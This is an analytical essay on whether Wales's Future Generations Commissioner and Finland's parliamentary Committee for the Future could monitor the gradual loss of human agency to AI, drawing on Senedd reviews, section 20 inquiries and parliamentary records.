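# Future-generations commissioners and parliamentary technology assessment as possible overseers of human agency

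## What would someone watching over human agency have to do?

Future-generations commissioners and parliamentary technology assessment offices are public bodies meant to make governments consider what happens after the next election. Wales has a commissioner who speaks for people not yet born, and Finland's parliament has a Committee for the Future. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment until 1995, and several European parliaments run similar offices today. None of these bodies was set up because of artificial intelligence.

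Some writers on AI nevertheless describe a risk that seems to call for such a body. They fear that people will slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government through many separate decisions to hand tasks to machines, each sensible enough at the time. No public body has the job of watching for this. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the risk in *Gradual Disempowerment* to distinguish it from the more familiar story in which AI systems seize control all at once.

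Human agency here means people's collective ability to shape, contest and reverse the decisions that govern their lives. It differs from an individual's sense of autonomy, since people can feel free in a country whose course they can no longer change. Delegation means handing a decision, or the work that in practice settles it, to an AI system. A minister who signs whatever the software drafts has delegated the decision, even if the minister legally made it.

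Delegation alone is little evidence that people have lost agency. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people routinely delegate while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and the authority they have handed over. On their account, agency requires a practical ability to challenge decisions and revise the arrangement through suitable institutions, but not supervision of every action a machine takes.

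### Why institutions have served people so far

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures mostly produce things people want, and ask what keeps it that way. People do so partly on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The larger reason, they argue, is that these systems have never been able to run without human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

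In their example, a customer can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas all earn money by supplying it, and the customer gets most of their money from their own paid work. None of the suppliers has to care about the customer. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for more than a century, so the economy is largely people producing things for other people. If AI does the work more cheaply, workers stop earning wages, and producers have less and less reason to cater to them.

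The same argument applies to governments. States have needed citizens to pay taxes, fill armies, staff offices and obey most laws without force, and this need gave rulers a reason to educate people and grant them rights. Rentier states, which live off oil or similar income, provide a partial historical test. They tax little, their citizens take less part in politics, and their rulers can buy the loyalty of elites and the military. Even these states need human soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order. A government that drew its revenue from AI firms and its policing from AI systems would lack that check as well. In culture, ideas that ruined the communities holding them have tended to die out with those communities, but ideas that machines produce and spread for one another would not face this limit.

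Competition drives the loss of human agency. A firm that insists on human review of every decision falls behind one that does not, and states face the same pressure from rival states. Attempts to fix this can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, citizens would have money to live on, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on their taxes.

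A loss of human agency could be hard to spot from the statistics that governments already publish, because these could all be improving. In the milder version of the scenario, GDP grows, crime falls and public services improve while people decide less and less of what happens.

This argument about incentives has critics. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback loops in such scenarios only make matters worse, so that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas past technologies met mobilisation, backlash and policy reversals. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Gradual Disempowerment* thought power was more likely to concentrate in a few human hands, or go to plainly misaligned AI, than to be lost by humanity as a whole. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a claim of permanent loss needs more evidence than a claim of serious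 or prolonged loss.

These objections count heavily against treating the scenario as a forecast, but much less against having a watcher. The kind of opposition Jedlička expects depends on people knowing what is happening, and a public body that told them would be one of the checks missing from the scenario. If power went to a small group of people, everyone else would still have lost the ability to contest decisions, and the same body could report that.

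### What there is to measure

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators of human influence for each of the three systems:

- In the economy, AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital; the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make; the amount AI systems spend without supervision; and the way wealth divides between AI-heavy industries and those that rely on people.
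- In culture, the proportion of widely consumed content that comes mainly from humans, how common and how deep relationships between people and AI systems are, and how good AI systems are at moving people emotionally, persuading them or inventing ideologies.
- In politics, the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether a person can still understand it; the part AI plays in courts, policymaking and the security services; and whether elections and other democratic channels still change outcomes.

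They also want someone to track effects between the systems, because a loss in one can cause a loss in another. They suggest early warning indicators for feedback loops, close study of AI's role in lobbying and financial regulation, where economic power turns into political power, and research on similar episodes during earlier technological changes. A labour ministry or a media regulator working alone would see only part of a feedback loop.

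Most of these indicators measure how much AI does, which can differ from how much people have lost. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a LessWrong post, gives the example that if everyone has AI write all their code, they may have lost nothing important, and many will be pleased. The post suggests adding interviews, asking people directly, and testing whether human reviewers merely rubber-stamp what AI proposes, by sending them cases they ought to reject and counting how many they approve. A commenter replied that such a test would catch the failures its designers expect but miss institutional ones, such as an office that spots an error but reacts too slowly or keeps quiet for fear of liability. Kulveit and colleagues concede the basic difficulty and list how to tell helpful augmentation from harmful displacement among the questions still to be researched.

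There is some evidence at the level of individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to rate 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers looked for conversations that might leave a user with false beliefs, or in which the user handed over a moral judgement or a value-laden action. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had sent feedback on, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not establish why. Users gave those cases a thumbs-up more often than average.

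That last finding is a warning against relying on satisfaction surveys. But the study examines single conversations, and it describes gradual disempowerment as more structural and more permanent. In one of its examples, someone who values a forest but is short of time asks an AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear it, and the draft misstates their view. That person can still write the next comment unaided. If most of the comments a planning authority received were written this way, the consultation would have stopped working, and nobody could tell from a single transcript. Anthropic could run the study because it holds the conversations, which a public body would have to request or have the power to demand.

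Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, goes further than most towards a working instrument, for culture only. The proposal is an index for each country or region, built from four scores: the human share of cultural production (p), the human share of decisions about what gets distributed (s), how far people still deal with each other and not with AI (r), and the diversity of what AI produces or selects (d). The index is a weighted sum,

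w_p·π_p + w_s·π_s + w_r·π_r + w_d·π_d,

where each π is a score and the weights w add up to 1. If any one score fell by more than a set number of points within twelve months, a compulsory review would follow, with the burden of proof on the organisations deploying the AI. Tying the trigger to the separate scores makes sense, since a weighted average can hold steady while one component collapses. Sahoo leaves the number of points open.

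Sahoo wants an automatic trigger because culture shapes what people want. If a cultural loss changes their wants, they will not feel they have lost anything and will not complain. The claim is hard to test, because contented people would not complain either. But if it is even partly right, an office that waits for complaints will start too late.

### From the job to five tests

*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes four kinds of intervention: measurement, limits on AI's influence, ways to strengthen human influence, and research on how a whole society of people and AI systems might stay in line with human interests. Its specific ideas include compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, progressive taxes on AI revenue, faster and more representative democratic procedures, and better forecasting tools. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the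 process, and they doubt that oversight boards would keep real control. They name no institution to do any of this, which leaves open who would compile AI's share of GDP, who would read the figure, and what the reader would then be obliged to do. For culture, Sahoo proposes permanent citizens' assemblies that could bind regulators, with a transnational body above them, but all of these would have to be built from nothing.

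Watching over human agency has four parts. Someone must collect evidence across sectors, judge whether a given change helps people or displaces them, and give warning while people can still reverse course. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes this point about early warning in armed forces, where small reductions in human control might go unnoticed until commanders have already ceded authority. Finally, someone with power must act on the warning. That will be hard for governments if *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) is right that visible emergencies keep drawing their attention away from the slow erosion of human agency.

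These tasks set five requirements for an overseer. Collecting evidence across sectors takes a wide remit and access to information, much of it privately held. Judging takes expertise in how both AI systems and institutions work. Getting someone to act takes some power over ministers, regulators or companies. Early warning depends on all of these and on the office staying in existence, because a slow trend shows up only in a long run of comparable figures. Its survival cannot be assumed, because an office that reports unwelcome trends for years will sooner or later face a government that would prefer not to hear them.

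| Test | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is its remit wide enough? | It may follow AI through the economy, culture and government on its own initiative | It covers some of these, or needs a request first | It covers one sector |
| Can it get the information? | It can require both public bodies and companies to supply it | It can require public bodies only | It relies on what others publish or volunteer |
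| Has it the expertise? | Its own staff can assess AI systems and their social effects | It borrows or buys in much of this knowledge | It has little of either kind |
| Can it make others act? | It can block or delay a decision | Others must answer it publicly but may refuse | Others may ignore it |
| Can it survive a hostile government? | An ordinary majority cannot abolish it or cut off its money | A law protects it, but an ordinary majority could repeal the law or starve the budget | It exists at the government's pleasure |

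Researchers who study long-term institutions have drawn up similar lists. Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, in *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, find that what these bodies achieve depends on their mandate, political access, resources and context. Rose and Hoffmann (2026), in *Democratic Governance for the Future*, give four criteria: effectiveness, feasibility, moral legitimacy and the capacity to outlast political change. Feasibility matters less for bodies that already exist. Legitimacy has no row of its own in the table, though what entitles an unelected official to obstruct an elected government is a serious question. In practice it tends to come up under the last two tests, because a body that people think is overreaching makes enemies who can close it.

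### Two kinds of candidate

A future-generations body is a public office or committee whose task is to represent people not yet born or too young to vote. Rose (2024), in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, searched the world's liberal democracies for bodies that speak for the unborn and have regular access to government or parliament across policy areas, and found 25, of which 16 still existed. They are attractive as overseers of human agency because their brief covers harm that builds up over decades, longer than most ministers serve. Rose and Hoffmann report that Israel's former commissioner declined to guess what later generations would want and tried to leave them the widest possible range of choices, which comes close to the idea of human agency, although AI was not the concern. But these bodies have their roots in sustainable development. The first four on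 Rose's list date from 1993, the year after the Rio summit on that subject, and much of their work since has concerned the environment.

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects on society, done to inform policy before those effects are fixed. A parliamentary technology assessment office does this for a legislature, either inside it or under contract to it. Many such offices also practise foresight, which is structured work on several possible futures rather than a prediction of one. Their advantage is a remit that crosses departments. The 1987 UN report *Our Common Future*, in a passage reprinted by the World Future Council, criticised the institutions facing linked problems as "fragmented, and working to relatively narrow mandates". An office that serves a whole parliament can follow a technology from the workplace to the courts, even when different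 ministries are responsible for each. It can also give legislators their own source of knowledge. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* says that the US Congress often relies on industry lobbyists, the executive branch and a small circle of experts of varying independence to understand AI. But an assessment ends when the report comes out, whereas the loss Kulveit and colleagues describe would run through many uses of AI at once and go on for years.

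Nobody designed either kind of body to watch over human agency, so giving them that job is a proposal. The five questions test it against what each body can do and has done.

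## What can Wales's Future Generations Commissioner do, and what has the office changed?

Wales's Future Generations Commissioner works under the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, the first law of its kind. The Act covers economic, social, environmental and cultural life, so the Commissioner may look into almost anything the Welsh public sector does, but getting a public body to change course is much harder.

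### How the Act works

Minnis (2026), in *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, explains the machinery in a briefing for the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. The Act starts from seven goals: a Wales that is prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, that has cohesive communities, and that has a vibrant culture and a thriving Welsh language. Fifty-five public bodies must work towards all seven. They include the Welsh Ministers, the councils and health boards, the national park authorities and the National Library. Each goes through the same cycle:

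1. It sets "well-being objectives" that contribute as much as possible to each goal. The Welsh Government must publish its own within six months of a Senedd election.
2. Alongside them it publishes a statement of the steps it will take, how it will find the money each year, and when it expects to meet the objectives.
3. It takes those steps, reports on its progress every year, and may revise the objectives as it goes.

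While doing this, a body must take account of five "ways of working": long-term thinking, prevention (stopping problems from arising or getting worse), integration (checking how one objective affects the other goals and other bodies), collaboration, and involvement of people with an interest in the outcome.

None of the seven goals concerns people's ability to contest or reverse decisions. Involvement comes closest to human agency, since a council that let software settle its housing list without telling anyone would struggle to claim it had involved its residents. Ministers track national progress with 50 indicators, one of which covers whether people feel they can influence local decisions. They must also publish a Future Trends Report within a year of each Senedd election, which local partnerships use in their planning.

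The Welsh Ministers appoint the Commissioner for seven years, after consulting a Senedd committee. Sophie Howe held the post from 2016 to 2023, and Derek Walker has held it since. The Commissioner's general duties are to act as guardian of the interests of future generations, chiefly by encouraging public bodies to think further ahead, and to monitor how far those bodies meet their objectives. The Commissioner may give advice, do research, review public bodies and make recommendations to them, and must publish a report in the year before each Senedd election.

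The Auditor General for Wales has a similar job, and must examine each body at least once between elections to see whether it followed the Act's principles when it set its objectives and took steps to meet them. Because their duties overlapped, the Auditor General and the Commissioner signed a memorandum to divide the work.

Every public body in Wales reports each year on its long-term aims, but the reports are hard to compare. The Senedd's Equality and Social Justice Committee reviewed the Act after ten years in *Fit for the Future?* (2026). Walker told the committee that bodies have no common framework for setting and measuring objectives, which makes it "impossible" to assess their progress. He also asked that they be required to send him their objectives, plans and annual reports, which they currently are not. The association of Welsh councils added that people often ignore the reports.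 To track a slow change, an overseer of human agency would need the same figures from every body each year, and the Act does not supply them.

### Section 20 reviews

The Commissioner's strongest power is the section 20 review, a formal inquiry into a public body under the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*. The Commissioner chooses the subject and may examine the steps the body has taken or proposes to take, and how well it is protecting the ability of future generations to meet their needs. The body must take part, give evidence and respond to any recommendations.

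Walker told the committee that bodies are "not required to deliver on those recommendations". Minnis describes a slightly stronger duty, to take all reasonable steps to follow the Commissioner's recommendations, but a body could still argue that a step is unreasonable. The Commissioner's power also covers only the public sector. If a health board used an AI system to decide which patients to see first, the board would have to give evidence about it, but the company that built the system would not.

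Howe held two reviews, the first of them on procurement in 2020. According to Wales247, it looked at how nine public bodies were spending £6.3 billion a year, and Howe concluded that money for buildings, goods and services often did not serve future generations. She also criticised the Welsh Government for failing to give clear leadership on spending.

The second review examined the Welsh Government itself. According to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales's *Section 20 review*, it opened on 31 January 2022 with published terms of reference. Howe's staff read the literature and the government's own documents, then held more than 40 evidence sessions with ministers, civil servants and people from other public bodies. The First Minister had agreed to cooperate.

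The government responded with a "continuous learning and improvement plan" for applying the Act across its departments. Four years later, Walker's staff were still meeting officials regularly to check on it, as he told the Senedd's Equality and Social Justice Committee in February 2026. This matters because officials can easily wait out a review that nobody follows up. But the plan is about how civil servants work, and particular decisions are difficult to trace to it. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, told the committee's inquiry that officials rarely see the review power used and that its effects are unclear. Howe replied, in effect, that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to get action. She may well be right, but when a threat gets action without a review, outsiders have little evidence to check.

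In February, Walker promised to announce a third review after the May 2026 election. Business News Wales, in *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026), reported the announcement on 15 July. The review, Project Ynni (*ynni* is Welsh for energy), is about how ministers and public bodies can move to renewable energy in a way that benefits communities more. A copy of the announcement published by Marine Energy Wales schedules public contributions for July and August and a decision on the review's exact focus for October. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales's page *Section 20 Review* (2026) confirms that the review has begun.

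Both of Howe's reviews looked at processes, whereas Walker wanted to review a policy that the public cares about. He told the February hearing that he was drawing on letters to his office and on the issues public bodies were asking him to take up. Although this is a sensible way to pick a subject that people will follow, it is unlikely to find a loss of agency that nobody has complained about yet. Sahoo's argument for automatic triggers in culture would apply here too.

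Reviews also cost more than the office's ordinary work. The office used to save for them in its reserves, but a change in accounting rules has stopped that, so a Commissioner who wants to investigate the government may first have to ask it for the money.

### What has changed in ten years

In April 2025, the Auditor General, Adrian Crompton, found that the Act was changing conversations and influencing long-term planning and some everyday decisions, but that some bodies had given it little or no explicit thought. He concluded that it was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended", as quoted by BBC News in *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*. He singled out the health service, which takes about half of the Welsh budget.

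The Senedd committee took evidence from May to December 2025 and largely agreed with him. Members found some good practice, but thought that rhetoric about the Act had too often exceeded what people saw in their own communities. They also spoke to nearly 350 members of the public. Few knew much about the Act, though most liked its aims once someone had explained them. Most of all, these people wanted to feel listened to, but they more often described tokenistic consultations and decisions that took no account of them. The committee did not use the term "human agency", but this is evidence about it, and the weakness existed before AI played much part.

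Walker says Wales is not on track to reach the seven goals. At a Senedd hearing in November 2025, he called the Act "underpowered".

The *Future Generations Report 2025* (2025) made 50 recommendations. In *Cymru Can*, a July 2026 briefing for new ministers, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales reported that 50 public bodies had answered them, or 89% of those under the Act at the time. These bodies had adopted 22% of the recommendations, accepted 30%, and accepted many more "in principle".

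The bodies choose these labels themselves and can call a recommendation adopted without doing anything new. The Welsh Government of the day published a reply to each of the 46 recommendations addressed to it. Ministers marked 6 as adopted, 12 as accepted and 12 as accepted in principle. They were considering another 12 for the future, rejected one, and called three "not applicable". One of the six adopted recommendations was for public bodies to involve the public more, and the evidence given was a law from 2021, four years before Walker made the request. Another was for a green skills plan, and ministers pointed to one from 2023.

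Other changes are easier to credit to the office. Before the 2025 report, 13 public bodies were accredited for paying the Real Living Wage, a voluntary rate. Walker recommended that all public bodies plan for accreditation, and by February 2026 four more had it. Only half of the 13 local partnerships of public services had assessed climate risks in their area, and all are now doing so. In both cases the office asked for a specific step that each body could take alone and that outsiders could count. Budgets have been much harder to influence. Walker said they had frustrated him and Howe more than any other part of their work with the government, because ministers say they apply the five ways of working to the budget but do not show how this changed any decision.

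The office's small size is part of the explanation. It receives about £1.6 million a year, and the economist Calvin Jones told the committee that it is trying to guide a public sector of almost £30 billion. That comes to about five pence for every £1,000. Ministers brought eight more bodies under the Act in 2024 without giving the office any extra funding for them. Staff gave 540 pieces of advice and support in one year and 825 in the first three quarters of the next, and Walker told the February hearing that they could not keep this up. The office has raised another £2.9 million over nine years, mainly from sponsors of its leadership course for young people.

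The best-known example of the office's influence is the 2019 decision by the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, not to build a relief road for the M4 motorway around Newport. Howe had argued against the road on the basis of the Act, but Drakeford gave the cost and the environmental damage as his reasons, so he might have decided the same way without her. Howe and several other witnesses told the committee how hard it is to prove that the Act caused any particular decision. A Commissioner can help to win an argument like this but can't stop a later government from reopening it, and the road is under discussion again. Emily Price (2026), in *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*, reported that Walker was urging the new government not to "take Wales backwards" just before it made an announcement about the motorway.

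### Encouragement or legal force

Several organisations told the committee that nobody has yet successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision. Food Sense Wales, which works on food policy, said people had tried and failed to use it against planning decisions on fast-food outlets.

Caer Smyth of Cardiff University explained to members why such cases are difficult. A court could probably enforce some parts of the Act, such as the duty to take account of the five ways of working, but these duties concern procedure. A judge can ask whether a council considered the long term before approving a takeaway, but a council that did so may still approve it. Similarly, a public body that had considered the long-term effects of handing a decision to AI, and recorded that it had, would be fairly safe in court whatever it then did.

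The office is frank about its position. Marie Brousseau-Navarro, the Deputy Commissioner, described three types of commissioner to the committee, from the strongest to the weakest:

| Type | What the commissioner does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Sets legal standards and checks that bodies meet them | Welsh Language Commissioner |
| Champion | Protects a particular group, usually on the basis of a declaration of its rights | Children's Commissioner |
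| Promoter | Encourages, advises and coaches | Future Generations Commissioner |

Walker called the promoter "the weakest type of Commissioner role". A regulator can cite a standard that a body has broken, and a champion can cite a right. Walker can cite neither, because the Act gives no enforceable rights to people not yet born, or to living people on their behalf. Jane Hutt, the minister then responsible for the Act, told the committee that this was an intentional policy choice.

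Jane Davidson, the former minister who first proposed the Act, supported the present model, as did Howe and Crompton. Walker wants any reform to keep the law relying more on shared responsibility than on sanctions. Health and environmental officials thought stricter enforcement would replace cooperation with compliance, and that bodies would do the minimum and keep their problems to themselves. Two academics recalled that Israel's commissioner could delay legislation and that the post lasted a single term. An office that depends on goodwill is less likely to provoke a government into closing it.

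Critics, including Wales Environment Link, a network of environmental groups, answered that advice suited the early years, when public bodies were learning their duties, and that ten years is long enough to learn them. The councils' association, whose members would be subject to any enforcement, complained that the Act sets no consequences when a policy fails to advance the goals. Climate Cymru, a campaign network, saw a lot of box-ticking. Suggestions for reform included an independent ombudsman to rule on breaches, a power for the Commissioner to issue directions, and a power to take public bodies to court. Howe wanted a narrower right, to apply to the courts when a body fails to do what a section 20 review requires.

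Encouragement seems well suited to bodies that share the Commissioner's aims and mainly lack the time or skill to pursue them, as with climate risk assessments. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, is different because each transfer of work to AI saves money for the body that makes it. To keep people in charge, a council that has just cut its planning department by using AI to draft decisions would have to spend money it has already counted as saved, and an office that relies on encouragement has little to offer it in return.

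The committee found opinion fairly evenly split and recommended a modest change. In recommendation 7, it asks the next government to strengthen accountability under the Act and to consider letting the Commissioner start legal challenges against decisions that go against the Act's principles and goals. With that power, the Commissioner could save a residents' group from having to pay for a case itself, but would face the same procedural limits Smyth described unless the Senedd also rewrote the duties.

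Recommendation 8 asks ministers to fix the problem with reserves immediately and, in the longer run, to consider having the Senedd appoint and fund the Commissioner. The committee wanted the law changed by early 2029, in time for Walker's successor. Members called it "unacceptable" that a technicality was limiting section 20 reviews, and they saw ministers' control of the budget as a threat to the office's independence and the candour of its advice. Walker told them in February that he submits an estimate of what he needs, often after the government has drafted its budget, and then receives the same 2% rise as everyone else.

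The former government showed little interest in new powers. Hutt saw no need to change enforcement further, and her official confirmed that the department had not considered the options put to the committee. Hutt was more open to adjusting how the government pays for reviews.

The government formed after the May 2026 election is more receptive. Plaid Cymru's manifesto promised to review the Act and work with the Commissioner so that it brings "meaningful, measurable change". This pledge is close to the committee's first recommendation, a rapid review with draft findings by June 2027, but it does not cover legal challenges or funding by the Senedd. In a July briefing, the Commissioner asked ministers for a fresh reply to the 2025 recommendations by 1 November. His office has also called for changes in the Senedd itself, including a Committee for the Future, in *Senedd for Future Generations*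 (2026).

### The office's work on AI

Walker's strategy for his seven-year term, Cymru Can, has five missions: carrying out the Act, climate and nature, health, culture and the Welsh language, and a well-being economy. AI and food are both "areas of focus" under the well-being economy mission.

The office has given much more attention to food than to AI. Heledd Morgan, the director who leads its AI work, told the February hearing that the office has limited capacity and that public bodies had "real energy and willingness" to work on food. Others were already doing a good deal on AI, so the office mostly brought people together. It sits on a leadership group for public-sector AI, has helped shape guidance, and contributed to an online course for public servants that presents AI in terms of the Act. Morgan said the aim was to weigh AI's risks and opportunities across the seven goals, and mentioned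 prosperity, environmental impact and Wales's responsibility to the rest of the world. The *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) has three pages on AI and five on food.

Only one of the Commissioner's 50 recommendations in 2025 mentions AI. In Recommendation 33, the Commissioner asked the Welsh Government for a commission to study how AI is changing public services, their workforce planning and the country's digital infrastructure, and to set a clear course for using it responsibly. Such a commission could have examined which decisions public bodies were handing over to AI and whether they could take them back, although the recommendation did not mention this.

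This is one of the three recommendations that ministers marked "not applicable". They said they already had a Strategic AI Advisory Group and ethical guidelines for public bodies. But the group had a different job, which was to advise ministers on their plan for adopting AI. Nobody has asked it to investigate how AI is affecting Welsh public services and publish its findings. Its members are volunteers who act in a personal capacity and have backgrounds in organisations such as Microsoft UK, the insurer Admiral, the Tony Blair Institute and the Wales TUC. Morgan spoke more warmly of the government's new Office for AI, which she said met a recommendation for a dedicated team. That office leads delivery of the AI plan, so it would be judging its own work if it also looked for harm.

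The Welsh Government's AI plan has four themes: economic growth, education, fair access to the benefits, and trustworthy use in public services. The plan's impact assessment better shows how the Act affects official thinking about AI, because civil servants had to work through each of the five ways of working.

Under long-term thinking, the assessment includes a commitment to consider future generations in every decision on AI, and lists sustainability, equality and prosperity as the goals technology should serve. The passages on integration and collaboration are mostly about joining up sectors and using Wales's small size to try things out. Under the Act, public bodies are meant to stop problems before they get worse. Oddly, the passage on prevention is mostly about the danger that Wales will adopt AI too slowly and be left behind, although officials are also told to be aware of AI's risks.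 The passage also describes two AI Growth Zones as welcome. These are areas where the UK government wants companies to build data centres, and one of them could bring £10 billion of investment.

In the most relevant passage, on involvement, officials acknowledged possible effects on workers, human rights and wider society, and promised the public and workers a part in designing AI services. If public bodies kept that promise, they would protect a meaningful part of human agency. The form then required officials to explain how the people most likely to be affected had helped develop the plan. They listed ministers, government departments and two advisory groups, but did not mention consulting the public.

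The assessment does not cover who may overrule an AI system, or how a public body would take back a decision it had delegated. Civil servants had followed the Act and produced a document about growth, skills, fairness and trust. According to the assessment, AI policy is reserved to the UK government. Welsh ministers can decide how Welsh hospitals and councils use AI, but have little say over the companies that make it.

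Walker's boldest move on AI came in November 2026, when he called for Wales to approve no new AI data centres until it had national guidance and safeguards (Stephen Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*). The scale of the plans helps to explain why. According to Senedd Research, in *Data centres in Wales*, the growth zone in South Wales alone could draw more than a gigawatt by the early 2030s, equal to 13% of Wales's electricity capacity in 2024. The Welsh countryside charity CPRW soon backed him, supporting a pause until the centres' combined environmental impact had been assessed (Shipton, 2026, *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*).

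So the Commissioner is willing to ask for a pause, and to consider many separate approvals together when each planning authority sees only its own. An overseer of human agency would have to do both. But ministers can refuse the pause, and the case for it is mainly environmental, an area where the office has its longest experience and most willing allies.

Nothing in the Act prevents a Commissioner from asking the same kind of question about decisions. A section 20 review could require every health board to explain which judgements it has passed to AI, how often staff overrule it, and whether they could still manage without it. Commissioners have opened three section 20 reviews in ten years, and the current one is about energy.

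## How does Finland's Committee for the Future work, and who listens to it?

Finland gave the job of thinking ahead to a parliamentary committee. The Committee for the Future (Tulevaisuusvaliokunta) consists of 17 of the 200 MPs in the Eduskunta, the Finnish parliament. Parties share out the seats according to their strength, as they do on other committees. As MPs, the members can vote on laws and budgets, unlike Wales's Commissioner, who is an appointed official. Several members have gone on to be prime minister, but the committee itself has almost no part in making law.

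### How the committee began

Two MPs with careers at Helsinki University of Technology did most to create the Committee for the Future. Martti Tiuri, a conservative, wanted parliament to assess new technologies. Eero Paloheimo, a Green, cared more about the environment and had entered politics to fight short-term thinking. Paloheimo persuaded a record 167 MPs to sign a motion for a constitutional amendment (Koskimaa and Raunio, 2023, *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures*). The amendment would have required every government to report to parliament on long-term challenges.

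Senior MPs and officials resisted, arguing that existing committees could look ahead themselves and that a committee covering every subject might get in the way of the others. But the Soviet Union had just collapsed, and the loss of trade had thrown an unprepared Finland into a deep recession. Parliament accepted the reporting duty in a weaker form, as a resolution instead of a constitutional rule. The government delivered its first report in 1993, and parliament created a temporary committee to respond to it.

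The committee became permanent in 2000, after a much closer vote than Paloheimo's signatures might suggest. The Constitutional Law Committee opposed the change by 13 votes to 4, but the full chamber approved it by 96 to 73 (Koskimaa and Raunio, 2020, *Encouraging a longer time horizon*).

The founders of the Committee for the Future avoided giving it anyone else's work. Unlike other committees, which examine the government's bills behind closed doors and at the government's pace, it examines no bills, holds many of its discussions as open seminars, and usually spends more than six months at the start of each term choosing its own projects. It relies more on academics and less on interest groups than other committees do. Its counterpart in government is the prime minister, so it can follow a subject across all the ministries, as an overseer of human agency would have to. Between 2000 and 2018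 it issued 82 statements, mostly on budgets and government reports, and only one dealt with legislation. When Koskimaa and Raunio studied it, the committee had four clerks and about €70,000 a year for research.

### From the government's report to parliament's demands

Once every electoral term, the government sends parliament a Report on the Future. Earlier cabinets chose a single theme, such as ageing in 2004, a carbon-neutral Finland in 2009 and work in 2017. The report now has two parts. Civil servants from all ministries write a broad analysis without political direction, and the government then chooses a theme for the other part.

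The analysis for the present term reached parliament in 2025. It contains four scenarios for 2045: a world of cooperation, a world of technology giants, a world of rival blocs and a world that is breaking apart. The civil servants also sketched four possible outcomes for each of 14 major uncertainties. In one of the outcomes for democracy and the rule of law, large companies hold power over both.

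Parliament invited 16 other committees to comment, and seven did. The Committee for the Future meanwhile took evidence in two rounds, described in its reply to the government, *Valiokunnan mietintö TuVM 1/2026 vp* (2026). In autumn 2025 it asked experts how good the analysis was. Members then picked seven themes for closer study in spring 2026, including the threats and opportunities of AI.

The experts thought the work was systematic and of high quality, but too general. The civil servants had not estimated how likely each scenario was, or considered who should do what if it came about. Some experts also pointed out that the analysis doesn't show who would have less room to act in each future, because it describes states and large structures and only briefly covers people's daily lives or their ability to act. This seriously limits its use for understanding human agency.

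Several ministries told the committee that foresight does not systematically inform budgets, which are still based largely on information about the past. Wales's Commissioners have made much the same complaint.

On 15 April 2026 the committee took its concerns to Prime Minister Petteri Orpo. According to the committee's minutes, twelve members attended the 55-minute meeting, which covered how to improve the reports and a proposed law on responsibility to later generations. *Punkt i protokollet PR 56/2026 rd* (2026), the record of the full chamber's debate on the reply, shows that one speaker repeated the experts' request for probabilities and asked what each scenario would mean for families, workers and people not yet born.

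The Eduskunta then adopted eight demands from the committee's reply and sent them to the government on 27 May, in *Eduskunnan kirjelmä EK 25/2026 vp* (2026). The most precise demand is that the government reverse the order of the two reports. The broad analysis would come out about a year before an election, when parties could use it, and the report on a chosen theme would come out at the start of the term, while ministers still have time to act on it. Koskimaa and Raunio found that the committee's replies usually reached the chamber at the very end of a term, when MPs were busy with other things, and the new order would help with this.

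The demand about AI is much vaguer. The government must raise the country's preparedness for the changes AI brings, and for uncertainty and constant crises in general. Parliament named no minister, measure or deadline, so ministers could cite almost any AI programme as their response. In Wales, the Commissioner had the most success with requests for a specific step that outsiders could count.

The government now has to explain in its annual reports how it has responded to the demands. They stay in force until the committee agrees to drop them, even if an election brings in a different government. The committee does follow them up. *Pöytäkirja TuVP 29/2026 vp* (2026), the minutes of a later meeting, records members discussing which experts to hear on the government's annual report for 2025 and its response to earlier demands. The committee has described such resolutions as binding on later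 governments, but Koskimaa and Raunio call them general guidelines at best. Many are so broad that responsibility falls on several ministries, which makes it hard to tell whether anyone has carried them out.

Governments have complied most clearly with demands about foresight. For example, all the ministries worked together on the present analysis because parliament had required it in the previous term. So the committee can change how the government studies the future. A well-drafted demand could probably make ministries include human agency in their next analysis, but getting them to change what they do about it would be harder.

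### What the committee has asked and heard about AI

In April 2021, while the committee was preparing a statement on the EU's foresight work, its members questioned OpenAI's language model GPT-3 about the United Nations' sustainable development goals. GPT-3 appeared as two invented characters, Muskie and Saara. The committee later announced that it might be the first parliamentary committee in the world to have consulted an AI at a hearing.

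Members noticed that the characters could argue differently, like people with different attitudes, and took this as a reason to keep exploring both the uses and the dangers of AI. It is also a good reason not to treat a language model as a witness, since whoever writes the character strongly influences its answers.

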